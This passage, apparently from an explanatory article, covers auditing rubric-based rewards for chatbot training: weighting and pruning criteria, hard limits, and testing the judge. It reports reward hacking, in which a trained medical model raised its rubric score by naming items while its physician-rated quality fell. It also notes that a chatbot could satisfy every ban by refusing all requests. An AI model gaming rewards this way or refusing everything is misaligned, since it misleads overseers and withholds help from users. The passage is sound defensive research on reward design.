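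*Not All Criteria Matter* uses a language model to weight the criteria. The model compares them two at a time and picks the one that matters more for the prompt. It gets each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree. An algorithm then finds weights whose ratios match the comparisons as closely as possible. Because the method uses only the prompt and the rubric, a criterion that every response passes can still get a high weight.

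On six benchmarks, these weights predicted human preferences better than equal weights did. In one of the paper's examples, equal weights favour an answer that names the wrong capital of France, because it has a heading and a friendly closing. But preference benchmarks contain few serious violations, so the result is weak evidence that a language model can weigh such violations correctly.

Weights chosen by experts can also be wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and computing tasks. GPT-5.5 played five specialists for each task, and each of them voted on whether each criterion was essential. If $n$ of $N$ panellists call a criterion essential, its content validity ratio is

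$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 when all five panelists rate a criterion essential and -1 when none do. In 12 rubrics every criterion had the same ratio, so there was no order to compare with the weights. Among the other 48, the rank correlation between weights and ratios averaged only 0.195. It was negative in 10 rubrics, which gave more weight to the criteria that the panel considered less necessary.

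The panel was simulated, so the human experts may have been right in some of the ten cases. With five votes per criterion, chance could also turn a weak positive correlation negative. Aich and colleagues also calculated the highest score a response could keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others, a measure that depends less on the exact order. The average was 95% of the full score.

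By the same calculation, a response that fails only D, by giving weapon instructions, gets 80% of the marks under equal weights, 77% under ENCORE and 97% under variance weights.

### The case for deleting criteria

Keeping every criterion increases the number of verdicts the judge must make. Scoring 200 responses on five criteria takes 1,000 verdicts, and dropping A and C would save 400. Yazdani and colleagues list the growing number of judge requests among the main drawbacks of long rubrics. Each extra criterion also shrinks the share of the reward that depends on the important ones.

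Useless criteria also add noise. Under the assumptions of the second table, an equally weighted sum of all five criteria ranks 61% of the pairs correctly, counting ties as half. Deleting E raises this to 73%, and deleting C as well raises it to 81%. ENCORE's weights reach 69% with all five criteria, because B's slightly larger weight breaks many ties in B's favour.

Deleting A changes nothing, and deleting D once C and E are gone lowers accuracy by less than one point. A developer who tested each deletion on held-out preference pairs would see good reason to remove C and E and almost no reason to keep the ban on weapon instructions.

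*PReMISE* tested this kind of pruning on reusable criteria drawn from human preference data. It scored both responses in each pair and dropped the criteria that didn't favour the preferred response often enough. Judges using the resulting rubrics predicted 68.6% of human preferences, up from 65.0% with the original ones, averaged over four data sets, three judges and two prompt formats.

Most of the gain from pruning came from one data set. When DeepSeek-V3 read the whole rubric and gave a single verdict, accuracy rose by 9.3 points on UltraFeedback, a general chat collection, but by only 1.8 on HH-RLHF, the most safety-related of the four data sets. The judges also did about as well without a rubric, averaging 68.7% compared with 68.5% with the pruned rubrics. These averages exclude one setting in which DeepSeek-V3 often failed to follow the required format. Pruning therefore mainly recovered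 accuracy that had been lost because of the original criteria.

The same study compared rubrics from six methods on structure, reliability, fit with human preferences and resistance to exploitation, and no method led on all four. Higher agreement between judges did not imply greater resistance to exploitation. Judges agreed much more closely on the rubrics from Inverse CAI than on those from Auto-Rubric (an alpha of 0.56 against 0.32), but responses that violated a criterion's intent still got a high score 52% of the time with Inverse CAI, compared with 30% for Auto-Rubric. Part of Auto-Rubric's advantage may come from its narrow criteria, which on UltraFeedback applied to only 3% of prompts on average.

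*PReMISE* excludes safety floors and hard policy constraints from its scope, since these should override preferences. Its pruning rule would therefore be wrong for D, and it might be wrong for E too. Suppose 20 of the 100 pairs are about dangerous activities, and 18 preferred and 8 rejected responses in those pairs include a warning. In the other 80 pairs, 22 preferred and 62 rejected responses include one. Raters like warnings where there is a danger and dislike them elsewhere, but the overall correlation of -0.30 does not show this. The developer should rewrite E to require a warning only when the request involves a danger.

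### Limits outside the weighted sum

Under a weighted sum, a response can make up for failing one criterion by passing others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows the damage this can do in medicine. Training a four-billion-parameter model with a summed reward raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, the kind of score that training targeted, from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

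The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by dropping that advice and mentioning an extra item or two.

The paper proposes sorting the criteria into two to five groups and giving credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response does something such as delaying urgent care, whatever else it contains. The full method scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and 35.0 on the detailed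 ones. The groups' scores are still added together, so a response can make up for failing one group by passing another.

A hard limit removes that possibility for the gravest violations. Let $g$ be 1 if a response respects every hard limit and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

$$R = g \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_j G_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where the sum covers only the remaining criteria. If D is a hard limit, a response with weapon instructions scores 0 however good the rest of it is. A cap is a softer version. One of the edits *PReMISE* uses to repair criteria limits a response to 2 points out of 5 if it contains a verifiably false claim.

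Judge errors do more harm on hard limits, because one wrong failure sets the whole reward to 0. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of compliant responses on each of ten hard limits, and the errors are independent, about 10% of fully compliant responses score 0. A developer should therefore keep the list short and have a stronger judge confirm each failure, which is practical when failures are rare. If every response in a group breaks a hard limit, they all score 0, and the rewards don't distinguish better responses from worse ones. A chatbot can also comply with every ban by refusing all requests, so the weighted sum still has to reward useful answers.

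### An order for the audit

The order of the tests matters because an early result can make a later one meaningless. Deciding how important each criterion is comes first, before anyone has seen statistics that might influence the decision. Testing the judge comes next, because errors in its verdicts affect every later step.

| Step | Data required | What the result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rate the harm of violating each criterion | The rubric | Turning the gravest criteria into hard limits and protecting them from deletion on statistical grounds |
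| 2. Test the judge | About 30 gold labels per criterion, plus responses written to violate it | Fixing the wording or replacing the judge; later results for a criterion count only if the judge passes |
| 3. Calculate pass rates and ties | Current responses | Judging unanimous criteria on a sample, but not deleting them |
| 4. Compare verdicts with human preferences, by type of request | Several hundred labelled pairs | Raising the weight of criteria that agree; rewriting or deleting low-harm criteria that don't |
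| 5. Look for duplicates and separate qualities | Several hundred responses judged on the same criteria | Merging duplicates; scoring separate qualities on separate scales |
| 6. Test for differential item functioning | Group labels and a fair way to match responses | Correcting the judge, or rewriting the criterion, if the difference is a bias |
| 7. Fit an item response model | At least 500 responses, and far more for rare failures | Choosing which criteria to judge when the budget is limited |
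| 8. Test the revised rubric | New pairs and new written violations | Adopting the changes |

Step 2 can include a test for criteria that require a response to contain something. *MetaRubric* (2026) examines whether a response keeps its credit for a criterion after losing the evidence the criterion requires. For E, the developer would delete the safety warning from a response that passed and have the judge mark it again. If the response still passes, the judge is rewarding something other than the warning.

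In the invented data set, step 1 makes D a hard limit. If the judge recognises written threats, A stays in the rubric and the developer can check it on one response in ten. With 512 responses per training step and a violation rate of 1.5%, this sampling has about a 95% chance of including a violation within four steps. Once a violation appears, the developer can go back to judging A on every response. B stays in the rubric and could get a larger weight. C needs gold labels. If the labels predict preferences and the judge's verdicts don't, the developer should fix the judge or the wording. If the labels don't predict preferences either, and a poor tone does little harm, it is reasonable to delete C. The developer adds the new condition to E and returns it to step 2.

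Step 2 and any steps that depend on it need repeating whenever there is a new judge, a reworded criterion or a new kind of violation. Steps 3 and 4 need fresh responses at regular intervals during training, because pass rates change as the chatbot improves. Step 1 needs repeating when the chatbot gets new users or new abilities, such as access to email, because the same violation may then do more harm.

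When a chatbot rarely fails a criterion, its new responses alone are a poor basis for retesting or retraining the judge on that criterion. In the experiment on online comments, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained the annoyance scorer with correct labels but only eight examples of annoyance. It scored 0.545, close to guessing, and adding 80 randomly chosen examples hardly helped. Developers should save failing responses from early in training, while the chatbot still produces them, and include them in every later test of the judge.
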